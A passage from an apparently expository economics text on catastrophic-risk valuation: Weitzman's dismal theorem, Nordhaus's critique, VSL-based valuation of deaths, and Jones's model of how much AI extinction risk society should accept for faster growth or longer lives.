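The more data there are, the further consumption must fall before extreme losses start to drive willingness to pay towards infinity. With ten degrees of freedom and γ = 2, the product of probability and value falls at first as consumption falls, and starts to rise again only when consumption is down to roughly 0.4% of its central forecast. With a hundred degrees of freedom, it starts to rise again only at around one part in 10^22. So with plenty of data, the infinite willingness to pay depends entirely on consumption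 levels at which nobody could be alive.

Weitzman's tail is much fatter than Martin and Pindyck's. In their power law with β = 4, each tenfold drop in consumption makes the outcome 10,000 times less likely. In Weitzman's Student-t forecast, a fall to a hundred-billionth of today's consumption is more than a third as likely as a fall to a ten-billionth. This is why Martin and Pindyck's model breaks down only when γ is high enough relative to β, while Weitzman's breaks down at any γ.

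### A floor under consumption

Weitzman deals with near-zero consumption by adding a floor, D, below which people die. He sets the utility of death at zero and the utility of any consumption above the floor at

U(C) = (C^(1−γ) − D^(1−γ)) / (1−γ)

Weitzman chooses D, the floor on consumption, by linking it to the value of a statistical life (VSL). With current consumption set at 1, V is the extra consumption people would require to accept a small risk of death, divided by that risk. In this model V equals U(1), because the marginal utility of consumption is 1 at current consumption. When γ is 2, D = 1/(1+V). Weitzman puts V for an individual at very roughly 100 times consumption, which makes the floor about 1% of current consumption. If V is 1,000, the floor is about 0.1%.

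The floor makes the price of future consumption finite, because an extra unit can never be worth more than D^(−γ). When γ is 2, this maximum is about 10,000 if V is 100 and about a million if V is 1,000. Under the dismal theorem, the price goes to infinity as V grows without limit, however much data people have. If V stays fixed and the data accumulate, the price approaches its true value. The practical question is therefore whether people know enough about the tail, given how large V is.

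Weitzman calls V a "VSL-like parameter" because it stands for the value of civilization, or even of life on Earth, rather than of one person's life. He presumes it is much larger than 100 and hopes to estimate it only to within a factor of about ten.

He illustrates this with a 0.5% risk of a catastrophe that ends all life, taking V as 1,000 and γ as 2. If society accepts the risk q, its expected utility is (1−q) × U(1). If it pays a share w to remove the risk, its utility is U(1−w). Setting these equal gives

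w = 1 − 1/(1 + qV)

Here qV is 5, so WTP is 83% of consumption. WTP would be 33% if V were 100 and 98% if V were 10,000.

This example has no fat tail, only one outcome with one probability, and WTP is high because V is high. The 83% also depends on how much time people have to make the payment. If V counts years of consumption, as the VSL figure of 100 does, 83% is a share of a single year's consumption. If people could spread the payment evenly over 40 years, with no time preference, the same V and risk would give a WTP of about 11% a year.

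A floor also changes the earlier power-law example. Suppose that any catastrophe that would destroy more than a certain share of consumption counts as a loss of exactly that share. With γ = 4 and the other inputs unchanged, WTP is as follows.

| Largest possible loss | WTP at β = 4 | WTP at β = 3.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.7% | 10.9% |
| 99% | 5.2% | 20.6% |
| 99.9% | 5.3% | 29.2% |
| 99.9999% | 5.3% | 49.9% |
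| No limit | 5.3% | 100% |

With the thinner tail, the floor hardly affects WTP. With the fatter one, WTP nearly doubles when the largest possible loss rises from 90% to 99%, but it stays far below 100% at any loss that people might survive.

### Would every tiny risk deserve unlimited spending?

William Nordhaus first criticized the theorem in 2009. A later draft, Nordhaus (2010), *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives the example of a killer asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. If utility is minus infinity at zero consumption, society should pay no matter how unlikely the impact is, even if its probability is 10^(−20). Nordhaus finds this unrealistic, since societies tolerate a tiny risk of disaster when removing it would be ruinously expensive. He suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, just as health economists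 put a finite value on preventing a death.

Weitzman accepts this, and his floor does the same thing. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), his reply to the earlier version of the criticism, he writes that real-world WTP is not 100% of output and that the infinity is only a limit. He argues that removing the infinity doesn't solve the problem, because the answer then depends on details nobody can check, such as where the floor lies or how fast the tail thins out. He adds that Nordhaus's own climate model uses CRRA utility. If that formula is unreliable at very low consumption, Nordhaus's results are also unreliable to the extent that extreme outcomes affect them.

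The second table supports both arguments. Any reasonable floor brings WTP well below 100%, as Nordhaus argues. But when the tail is fat, WTP still ranges from about 11% to 29% across floors that all look defensible, a difference that would be enough to change many decisions.

The asteroid example also raises the problem of choosing among threats, because the theorem could not help society choose if several threats each justified spending everything. Weitzman replies that they don't all have equally fat tails. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to be fairly certain that the chance of a very large impact in the next two centuries is small. He puts the chance of a climate cataclysm over the same period at around 1%, thousands of times higher. He is also less worried about genetically modified crops than about the climate, because nature has already tried countless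 combinations of genes and modified plants seem unlikely to outcompete wild ones. He admits that these comparisons may be "little more than raw intuition."

### How fat are the tails that people have observed?

Nordhaus also argues that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Consumption has to be able to approach zero, the tail has to be fat, and risk aversion has to be high enough for that tail. To see whether real tails are fat enough, he measured how much output per person fell over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in about 1.1% of country-years, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices.

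He then estimated the tail exponent, which plays the same role as β, at about 4.2 for all large declines. He concludes that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if γ were at least 4, which he considers higher than economists normally observe.

Nordhaus's evidence is less reassuring than this conclusion. Martin and Pindyck cite a range of 2 to 5 for γ, which includes the threshold of 4. That threshold is for expected utility. Weitzman's measure is expected marginal utility, which becomes infinite when γ is only 3 if the exponent for cumulative probabilities, the kind Nordhaus uses, is 3. For declines of more than 70%, Nordhaus estimates an exponent of only 2.4, with a standard error of about 0.75. With an exponent of 2.4, even expected utility is infinite once γ reaches 3.4. This estimate is weak because there are few such declines, his ten-year periods overlap, and the most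 extreme cases all come from Liberia. But it suggests that the tail is fatter for the largest declines, which matter most. Past declines also struck one country or region at a time, while others could still trade and send aid.

Nordhaus also argues that physical limits can cut off the tail of the distribution. The risk in Weitzman's climate example comes from climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Antarctic ice cores show that temperature and carbon dioxide moved together over 400,000 years. Each raises the other, so the simple relationship overstates the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature. Nordhaus therefore treats the ice-core estimate of about 11°C as an upper limit, and would cut off the distribution at around 12°C. If warming has a limit, expected utility is finite.

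Weitzman responded to this kind of argument in his original paper. Even if physics limits the temperature, he writes, nobody knows how much harm a temperature that high would do. In most climate models, damage grows roughly with the square of warming, a formula economists chose mainly because it was familiar. An exponential formula that Weitzman prefers fits modest warming about as well. If both are set so that 3°C of warming reduces consumption by 3%, the usual formula gives a loss of 33% at 12°C and 58% at 20°C, while the exponential one gives 39% and 74%. Both formulas are guesses when applied to temperatures that the Earth has not had for hundreds of millions of years, and Weitzman expects far greater losses than either gives.

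They disagree about the probabilities too. Weitzman took 22 published studies of climate sensitivity and found the level that each gave a 5% chance of exceeding. He averaged these levels and used the result, about 7°C, as his own 5% level. Nordhaus objects that this averaging throws away information. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, a proper combination would rely almost entirely on the larger one. Weitzman answers that the studies are different models, not samples of different sizes from the same one. He adds that even if Nordhaus were right and the chance of very high warming fell from 5% to 2%, he would still find it disturbing.

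Both positions are reasonable. Pooling researchers' data narrows the tail when they have independent data about the same quantity, but averaging their distributions keeps the tail wide when they disagree about which model is correct.

### Does an infinite price mean unlimited spending?

Weitzman's theorem is about the price of one extra unit of future consumption, and he treats an infinite price as equivalent to a WTP of 100%. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and Antony Millner, have examined whether the first implies the second. A short calculation shows why it need not.

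Suppose society can give up a share x of its consumption today and be sure of receiving an extra x in the future, with no time preference. The first unit saved has infinite value, so society should save something. But once it has saved x, future consumption can't fall below x, so one more unit there is worth at most x^(−γ). That unit is worth (1−x)^(−γ) today, which is more than x^(−γ) if x is more than a half. So society should never save more than half of its consumption, however fat the tail is.

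The result is different if the money removes the risk altogether. In Martin and Pindyck's model, welfare is minus infinity when the tail is fat enough, and removing the risk makes it finite, so any sacrifice short of everything is worthwhile. Weitzman reaches a similar result when he assumes exponential damages and lets V grow without limit. But WTP is only an upper limit on spending, and Weitzman adds that his result doesn't mean society should spend 100% of consumption on climate change.

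If β is below 3 and γ is 4, the model cannot compare a policy that reduces a risk without removing it to doing nothing. L is infinite at any arrival rate, so welfare is minus infinity even if a policy halves the number of catastrophes. Nordhaus similarly observes that Weitzman's theorem contains no policies. He argues that if no policy can prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, those impacts should not influence what society does about the others.

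Critics have also argued that society can wait, learn how bad the problem is and then change course. Weitzman doubts that this would work for the climate, because about 35% of the carbon dioxide people emit is still in the atmosphere after 100 years, and about 20% after 1,000 years. Waiting is a good strategy only if people can learn quickly and then undo the damage.

### Can a thin tail justify more spending than a fat one?

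Pindyck argued in 2011 that once marginal utility has an upper limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. A variation on the power-law example shows the same thing. With β at 3.15 and a largest possible loss of 99%, WTP was 20.6%. If the catastrophe arrives just as often but does no harm about 66% of the time and destroys 70% of consumption the other 34%, the average loss is still 24%. This distribution has no fat tail, since no loss exceeds 70%, but WTP is higher, at 27.6%.

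The two-outcome catastrophe causes more losses that are severe but not extreme. When utility has a floor, many losses of 70% can do more harm than a very small number of losses of 99%. If losses under the power law could reach 99.9%, however, WTP would be 29.2%, and the fat-tailed risk would again have the higher WTP. So a fat tail alone doesn't determine how much society should pay. The probability of large but ordinary disasters also matters, and is usually easier to estimate.

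### Extinction as a single outcome

Weitzman and Nordhaus both mention machines in passing, but neither makes a numerical estimate for AI. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" with pandemics, asteroids, nanotechnology and a few other threats that might be as bad as catastrophic climate change. He says each may deserve its own analysis, including an estimate of how much probability lies in the extreme tail. He suspects none of them is as critical as climate change, but he gives reasons only for genetically modified crops and asteroids. Nordhaus includes "robotic enslavement" among the exotic events that make tails worth studying.

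The dismal theorem applies less directly to extinction than to climate damage. It requires a range of ever-worse outcomes whose harm grows faster than their probability falls. Extinction is a single outcome, and nothing worse lies beyond it on the scale of consumption. Its expected cost is its probability times its value, which is finite if the value is finite. For any γ above 1, Weitzman's floor gives a WTP to remove a one-time extinction risk of δ of

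w = 1 − (1 + (γ−1)δV)^(−1/(γ−1))

This formula extends the one behind his 83% to other values of γ. A tenfold error in the risk has the same effect on WTP as a tenfold error in V. Greater risk aversion lowers WTP if V stays the same. When δV is 5, WTP is 99% at γ = 1, 83% at γ = 2 and 70% at γ = 3. At a higher γ, each further cut in consumption hurts more, so people are less willing to make a big sacrifice even to stay alive.

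Uncertainty about the risk doesn't create a fat tail here either. Weitzman's result depends on an unknown spread that could be arbitrarily large, but a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose people think AI's one-time extinction risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. Expected utility depends only on the average risk, so they should act as if the risk were about 10%.

The same kind of uncertainty about a yearly risk makes long-run survival more likely. If the risk is certain to be 1% a year, humanity has a 67% chance of surviving 40 years. If it is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the chance is 72%. The average risk in the first year is 1% in both cases, but each year of survival makes it more likely that the true risk is zero.

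A fat tail could still matter for AI disasters short of extinction, such as an economic collapse that AI might help to cause and whose scale nobody can predict from past experience. With Weitzman's floor, every outcome below D counts as death, so the far end of the tail becomes a probability of extinction. His argument about limited data is then a reason not to set that probability at zero just because nobody has seen such an event, though it doesn't establish what the probability is.

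WTP becomes unlimited only if extinction counts as an unlimited loss. In the formula above, w approaches 100% as V grows, however small δ is. V is unlimited if extinction counts as zero consumption under CRRA utility with γ of 1 or more, or if society gives full weight to an endless series of future generations, which the next section discusses. Nordhaus's asteroid objection then applies unchanged. A 10^(−20) risk from AI would justify the same sacrifice as a 10% risk, and so would an equally tiny risk from a virus or an asteroid.

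The benefits of AI can create the opposite problem, because under log utility infinite consumption would be worth almost any risk. A model with no limit on either the harm of extinction or the value of growth would have both an infinite loss and an infinite gain, and nobody could calculate which was larger.

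## How is a catastrophe valued when it kills people?

A model can value a deadly catastrophe only if it assigns death a finite utility. Plain CRRA utility doesn't do this when γ is 1 or more, because utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Setting the utility of death at zero doesn't solve the problem by itself. With γ above 1, every living person's utility is a negative number, so death would count as an improvement. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones therefore also adds a constant, ū, to the utility of being alive:

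u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

The zero point of utility is arbitrary, but the gap between life and death matters, and ū sets its size. When γ is above 1, ū is also the ceiling that utility approaches as consumption grows without limit. Weitzman's floor sets the same gap, because it is the consumption level at which this utility equals zero.

### The value of a year of life

Jones chooses ū so that the model matches what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death. A year at consumption c provides u(c) units of utility, and one more unit of consumption provides u′(c) = c^(−γ). A year of life is therefore worth u(c)/u′(c) units of consumption. Dividing by c expresses this in years of consumption:

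v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c) = ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

When γ = 1, v(c) is ū + log c. Jones spreads the average American's VSL of $10 million over 40 remaining years, which gives $250,000 a year, about six times yearly consumption of $40,000. With today's consumption set to 1, v = 6 requires ū = 6 when γ = 1, ū = 7 when γ = 2, and ū = 6.5 when γ = 3. The table uses these values of ū to show v at other levels of consumption.

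| γ | v at half of today's consumption | v today | v at twice | v at five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 6 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6 | 13 | 34 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 6 | 25.5 | 162 |

Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, because each extra unit of consumption adds less utility, while losing a year of life still removes all of that year's utility. At γ = 2, a person's yearly utility is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, however much they consume.

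The formula works badly for people whose consumption is far below the American average. Jones notes that U.S. living standards are around 50 times those of the least developed countries. At γ = 2, utility at a fiftieth of U.S. consumption would be 7 − 50 = −43, which implies a life far worse than death. Yet people who live on that little clearly want to go on living. Jones concludes that the poor would accept larger gambles for higher living standards than the rich would. That is plausible, but we can't use a formula fitted to the average American to estimate how much larger those gambles would be.

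Some evidence also contradicts the rise in v. In this model, a 1% rise in consumption raises the VSL by γ + 1/v percent, or about 2.2% when γ is 2. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) cite estimates that the VSL rises by only 0.5% to 0.6% for each 1% rise in income, and a proof by Kaplow that figures this low are inconsistent with γ above 1. If those estimates are right, doubling income would lower v from 6 to a little over 4, so growth would weaken the case for caution. A model that combines a γ from financial markets with a VSL from labor markets uses two inconsistent numbers.

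The starting value of 6 for v is uncertain too. Martin and Pindyck report estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) of $9 million to $13 million from couples' job choices, but only $3 million to $4 million from soldiers' decisions to re-enlist. The soldiers' estimates would make v about 2.

### Counting deaths as lost consumption

Martin and Pindyck wanted to compare pandemics with economic disasters, so they convert deaths into lost consumption. They keep plain CRRA utility and treat death as a fall in consumption to a fraction ε of its former level, which they choose so that the loss matches the VSL. If the VSL is s times lifetime consumption, then

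ε = [1 + s(γ−1)]^(−1/(γ−1))

They set s at 7, near the middle of a range of 3 to 10. At γ = 2, ε is 12.5%, so a death is as bad as a permanent 87.5% cut in one person's consumption. At γ = 4, the formula gives an ε of 36% (the paper prints 42%). ε rises with γ because a given cut in consumption hurts more, so a smaller cut is as bad as a death.

If a catastrophe kills a share ψ of the population at random, the equally bad cut in everyone's consumption is

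1 − [1 + sψ(γ−1)]^(−1/(γ−1))

A pandemic that kills 5% of people, roughly the toll of the 1918 flu in Europe and the United States, is as bad as a 26% cut in consumption at γ = 2 and a 21% cut at γ = 4. For death tolls of up to 10%, Martin and Pindyck put the equivalent cut at three to five times the share who die.

*Averting Catastrophes*, an earlier paper by Martin and Pindyck, used a higher multiple of at least five, assuming that a life is worth six times lifetime consumption. With s = 6 and γ = 2, the formula gives a multiple of 5.7 when 1% of people die, 4.6 when 5% die and 3.8 when 10% die. The multiple is therefore at least five only if no more than about 3.3% of people die, a smaller share than the 1918 flu killed. It keeps falling as the toll rises and must eventually drop below 1, since consumption can't fall by more than 100%.

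In the milder of two assumed scenarios, a pandemic strikes once every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population. With γ = 3 and ρ = 5%, society would give up about 10% of its consumption forever to avoid such pandemics. In the more severe scenario, pandemics strike twice as often, and society would give up 18%.

About 40% of the milder figure comes from background risk, which in this model means deep recessions. Without recessions, society's WTP to avoid pandemics would be about 6%. The results also depend on the VSL. Lowering s from 7 to 3 cuts WTP roughly in half. Martin and Pindyck assume that a pandemic doesn't change the consumption of those who survive. They acknowledge that a pandemic can also damage the economy, which would raise these figures.

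### From small risks to large ones

Economists infer the value of a statistical life (VSL) from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. If a set of policies lowers the chance of such an event over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points, only five or six times the reduction in a typical VSL study. This saves 181,500 American lives on average. At a low VSL of $7 million, and with heavy discounting for the delay, the benefit is worth at least $646 billion.

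The risks discussed for AI can be far larger. The table shows how a person with Jones's utility function (γ = 2, v = 6) would respond to a one-time risk of death if their consumption would otherwise stay constant. The first method multiplies the risk by v. The last column shows how much their consumption would have to rise permanently for them to accept the risk.

| One-time risk | Risk × v | WTP to remove it | Rise in consumption needed to accept it |
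|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 15% | 90% | 47% | No rise is enough |

At a 1% risk, simple multiplication is accurate enough to estimate both what people would pay to avoid the risk and what they would demand to accept it. At 10%, it overstates the first and greatly understates the second. WTP can't exceed what a person has, so the price of each further percentage point of risk has to fall, while compensation has no such limit. When γ is 2, utility can rise only from 6 to 7, so no increase in consumption makes up for a risk above one in seven. With log utility, a person would accept a 15% risk if their consumption nearly tripled.

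For AI, WTP is the right measure if society already faces a risk and is deciding how much to spend on removing it. If society is instead deciding whether to adopt a technology that brings both danger and growth, the question is whether the growth is enough compensation for the danger.

Hugonnier and colleagues used data on the health and insurance spending of about 8,000 people to estimate a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $8.4 million, but found that the same people would pay only $447,000 to avoid certain death. Martin and Pindyck cite this study, which suggests the opposite of their expectation that people might pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death. The value of avoiding certain death exceeds the VSL only when measured by the compensation people would demand to accept it, since hardly anyone would accept it for any sum.

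Martin and Pindyck calculate that valuing the whole U.S. population at the value of a statistical life (VSL) gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years. They conclude that adding up individual VSLs overstates what society would pay when a catastrophe threatens many people.

However, the VSL rises with the risk a person already faces, because money is less useful to someone who is less likely to live to spend it. If death has zero utility and people get no satisfaction from leaving money to others, someone with a 50% chance of dying would pay twice as much for the same small reduction in risk as someone with almost no risk. People who think AI is very likely to kill everyone should therefore value each small reduction in that risk at more than the standard VSL implies.

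The value of surviving also depends on what survivors can expect. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a WTP of 70% of yearly consumption or more to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction in the case corresponding to γ = 1, compared with 45% from the formula behind the table. In its model, survivors enjoy lasting AI-driven prosperity, so extinction destroys more than it would if consumption stayed at today's level. With a more curved utility function, society would either not build the technology or give up almost all its consumption to avoid the risk.

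### One chance in ten that everyone dies

In Jones's model, the certain death of 10% of the population is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying in both cases and social welfare is the sum of individual expected utilities. Jones writes that many people feel the two shouldn't count equally, and that less extinction risk might be acceptable in a model that reflected this.

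Catastrophe aversion means preferring the certain loss of a few lives to a small chance of losing a great many, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. Suppose the value of having a share n of the population alive is √n instead of n. A 10% chance of extinction then gives an expected value of 0.9, the same as the certain death of 19% of the population, because √0.81 is 0.9. The 10% chance of extinction is therefore nearly twice as bad as the certain death of 10%. The square root is only an illustration, and the VSL evidence can't show how much the curve should bend, because it comes from people's choices about their own risk.

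The case for treating the two options equally is that neither gives any individual a better chance of living. The gamble also has the advantage of spreading the outcome equally and leaving nobody to grieve. But Pindyck and Martin note that people often pay more to protect an identified person than a statistical one. This may raise what people would pay to avert an extinction, because everyone knows they would be among its victims, whereas nobody knows beforehand who would die in a pandemic.

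The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought it lay between the two wars, because only extinction ends the future. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* reports on three samples, with 2,507 people in total, from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants thought that humanity should prevent extinction but didn't consider it uniquely bad compared with near-extinction from which people could recover. This suggests that the instinct Jones describes may be weaker than he supposes, though it isn't a direct test, because the study compares catastrophes of different sizes and not a gamble with a certain loss.

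### Future generations as one added term

Parfit's reason for treating extinction differently is the loss of everyone who would have lived later. A model can include them by adding one term to the loss. Suppose births replace deaths, a fraction m of people die each year, and yearly utility is constant. The discounted years of life ahead of a person alive today add up to 1/(ρ+m). If all later people count as well, the total per person is 1/ρ. Extinction is then worse than the deaths of everyone now living by a factor of

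1 + m/ρ

The added term, m/ρ, is the weight of future generations relative to the present one. With m at 1%, as in Jones's model, this weight depends only on ρ. The table shows what people alive today would give up each year to remove a one-time 1% extinction risk, again with γ = 2 and v = 6.

| ρ | Added term for future generations | WTP to remove a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Future generations ignored | 0 | 5.7% |
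| 2% | 0.5 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 1 | 10.7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 40% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 86% |

At the values of ρ that macroeconomists use, counting future generations raises WTP by about half or less. As ρ approaches zero, their welfare outweighs everything else and WTP approaches 100%.

Jones includes future generations through the discount rate. His welfare sum covers everyone who will ever be born, so a higher birth rate works like a lower ρ. Martin and Pindyck include them implicitly, by counting deaths as the gap between the population that would have existed without pandemics and the actual population. After a pandemic that gap never closes, and it widens as the population grows. The model therefore also counts descendants who are never born as deaths, each valued at the same VSL as a victim. However, Martin and Pindyck note that economists and philosophers disagree about the social value of having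 more people.

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments shouldn't base policy on a large term for future generations. Many people reject the idea that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. Policy built on that idea would also impose extreme costs on people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept it. Shulman and Thornley find that the ordinary calculation is enough to justify spending much more than governments do now. About 80% of the life-years that Americans would gain from preventing a catastrophe in 2035 belong to people already alive in 2025, so about $517 billion of the $646 billion benefit goes to them. Shulman and Thornley would add only what living people are willing to pay for the long-term future, for example to build refuges that would help civilization recover.

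### What people say about preventing extinction

Surveys offer some evidence of how much living people care about preventing extinction, though they don't measure it in money. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants called preventing extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources. But they saw it as one of several important issues, and said the chance of extinction would have to be around 30% before preventing it became the highest priority. Reasoned arguments did little to change their minds.

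The 30% threshold and the formula measure different things, so the high threshold doesn't necessarily contradict the formula, which gives a WTP of 37.5% of consumption for a 10% risk and 64% for a 30% risk when γ is 2. People could be willing to pay a great deal for guaranteed survival and still put health care or poverty first if they doubt that more money would make extinction less likely. The participants also didn't have to give anything up. To measure their WTP, researchers would have to specify a risk reduction, tell participants that the policy would achieve it, and ask how much extra tax they would pay for it.

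## How large an extinction risk do the models accept for faster AI growth?

In Charles Jones's model of a one-time decision about AI, society should accept an extinction risk of about 2% to 35% in exchange for 10% yearly growth, depending on its risk aversion (γ). If AI also doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk exceeds 25% at every γ he tries. These figures come from his 2023 working paper; the final version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

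In both of Jones's models, a planner adds up everyone's welfare and decides for society whether to use AI. Death has a utility of zero, and a year of life is worth six years of consumption to the average American, as in the previous section.

### Using AI for a limited time

In the simpler model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g and carries an extinction risk of δ in every year of use. Society chooses a number of years, T, and then switches AI off, after which consumption stays constant forever. Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at the start, so expected welfare is proportional to

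e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives. One more year of AI raises consumption by the proportion g. It also brings a probability δ of losing all later life, and each lost year of life is worth v(c) years of consumption. Society should therefore continue as long as g is larger than δ × v(c), and stop when

v(c) = g/δ

Population and time preference drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

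Jones assumes AI raises annual growth, g, to 10%, a deliberately generous figure given that U.S. growth has averaged about 2% for 150 years. He tries yearly extinction risks, δ, of 1% and 2%, and calls both "completely made up". At 1%, g/δ is 10, so in the model society should use AI until the value of a year of life rises from six to ten years of consumption.

| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
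|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With log utility, v(c) is 6 + log c, so c has to rise about 55-fold (e⁴) for v(c) to reach 10. U.S. income per person has risen only about 18-fold since 1870. At γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 1.57.

At a yearly extinction risk of 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is worth six years of consumption, which is more than 5, so society should not use AI at all, whatever its γ. The break-even risk is 10% divided by 6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones fits every version of the model to the same value of life today, so risk aversion affects only how long society should use AI, not whether it should start. If a year of life were worth only two years of consumption, as soldiers' job choices imply, society should use AI even at a yearly risk of 2%. It would continue for 30 years with log utility and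 accept a 45% chance of extinction, or for about seven years at γ = 2 and accept a 13% chance.

This model overstates the case for AI by assuming that the economy doesn't grow without it. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds 2% growth whenever AI is off and spreads the risk over the years of use. With utility close to logarithmic and a yearly risk of 1%, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. At γ = 2, society should not start using AI. AI adds only eight percentage points of growth, so starting would be worthwhile only if v were below 8. With ρ at 5%, the corresponding value of a future that grows without AI is 8.8, which is above that limit.

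### A single gamble at the moment of adoption

In Jones's other model, society either adopts AI permanently or never does, and the whole extinction risk falls at the moment of adoption. Let U be the welfare of a future in which humanity survives. Society should adopt AI if (1−δ) × U(AI) is larger than U(no AI). The risk cutoff, which is the largest one-time risk worth taking, is therefore

δ* = 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI)

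To find U, Jones adds up the discounted utility of everyone alive in each future year. People are born at a rate b and die at a rate m, so the weight on each later year shrinks at the rate r = ρ − b + m. Consumption starts at 1 and grows at g. When γ is above 1, a person's yearly utility is the ceiling ū minus a shortfall, and growth shrinks that shortfall at the rate (γ−1)g. A quantity that starts at 1 and shrinks at a constant rate x adds up to 1/x over all time. So, per person alive today,

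U = ū/r − 1/(γ−1) × 1/(r + (γ−1)g)

Jones sets ρ − b at 1% and m at 1% (a life expectancy of 100 years), so r is 2%. Growth without AI is 2%. At γ = 2, ū is 7, and welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without AI and 350 − 1/0.12 ≈ 341.7 with 10% growth. The cutoff for extinction risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7 ≈ 4.9%.

He also considers a singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite at once. The shortfall disappears, U is 350, and the cutoff rises only to 7.1%. The formula for this case shows why it is so low:

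δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g/r)

At γ = 2 this is 1/7 × 1/2, or about 7%, because today's utility is one-seventh below its ceiling and ordinary growth would remove half of the total discounted shortfall even without AI.

The table gives cutoffs for faster growth, for longer lives and for both together. "Longer lives" means that AI halves the death rate to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The row for γ = 1.5 and the column for longer lives alone are new calculations using Jones's formula, and the other figures are his. He uses γ = 1.01 to approximate log utility.

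| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | Longer lives alone | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 28% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 26% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 26% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 25% | 26.5% | 27% |

The first two columns of cutoffs depend heavily on γ. With log utility, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. Bounded utility is the assumption that most favors caution, and with a γ of 2 or more, the cutoff is only a few percent even for unlimited wealth. But the evidence doesn't settle the value of γ. Evidence from finance and macroeconomics suggests 2 to 5, while *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, treats 1.5 as realistic for individuals.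 Lowering γ from 2 to 1.5 doubles the cutoff for 10% growth.

Published guesses about the actual risk fall on both sides of these cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner report that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that AI causes extinction, or something close to it, by 2100 at about 3%. The heads of leading AI companies have mentioned 10–25%. At γ = 2, if AI brings only faster growth, society should adopt it if the Metaculus figure is right and reject it if the company leaders' figures are. If AI also doubles life expectancy, society should adopt it in both cases. The comparison is loose because these guesses cover decades, while the risk in Jones's model falls in a single moment.

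### Why longer lives escape diminishing returns

Growth can only bring people closer to the ceiling on yearly utility, and at γ = 2 the average American is already at six-sevenths of it. A longer life adds extra years at close to that level. Halving the death rate lowers r from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the discounted number of years ahead, 1/r, from 50 to 67. A 25% extinction risk would bring the expected number back to 50, which is why the cutoffs are about 25% and γ hardly changes them. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units".

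Longer lives are the strongest argument in the model for going ahead, since the argument holds even at the high risk aversion that makes growth a poor reason to gamble. But it depends on AI being the only way to get them. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate anyway, but 50 years later, the cutoff for extinction risk falls from 29% to 20% at γ = 2 with 10% growth from AI. If medicine would take only 20 years, it falls to 12%. The model also assumes that the death rate halves on the day AI is adopted, whereas new treatments would take years to develop and test.

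The claim about units is also open to dispute. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), also by Growiec and Prettner, points out that people can partly insure against their own deaths by having children, unless their preferences are purely selfish. Nobody can insure against extinction that way. A society whose preferences aren't purely selfish would therefore accept less extinction risk than Jones assumes in exchange for the same cut in the death rate. If it counted extinction as twice as bad as the loss of the ordinary future without AI, the 29% cutoff would fall to 17%, and the 4.9% cutoff for growth alone to 2.5%.

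### How the discount rate changes the cutoff

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cutoff. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, so that r without AI is 0.55%. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't affect mortality, the cutoff falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3. It falls because extinction would end a future that counts for more, and because ordinary growth would bring people close to the ceiling on utility for most of that future even without AI. The cutoff approaches zero as r does.

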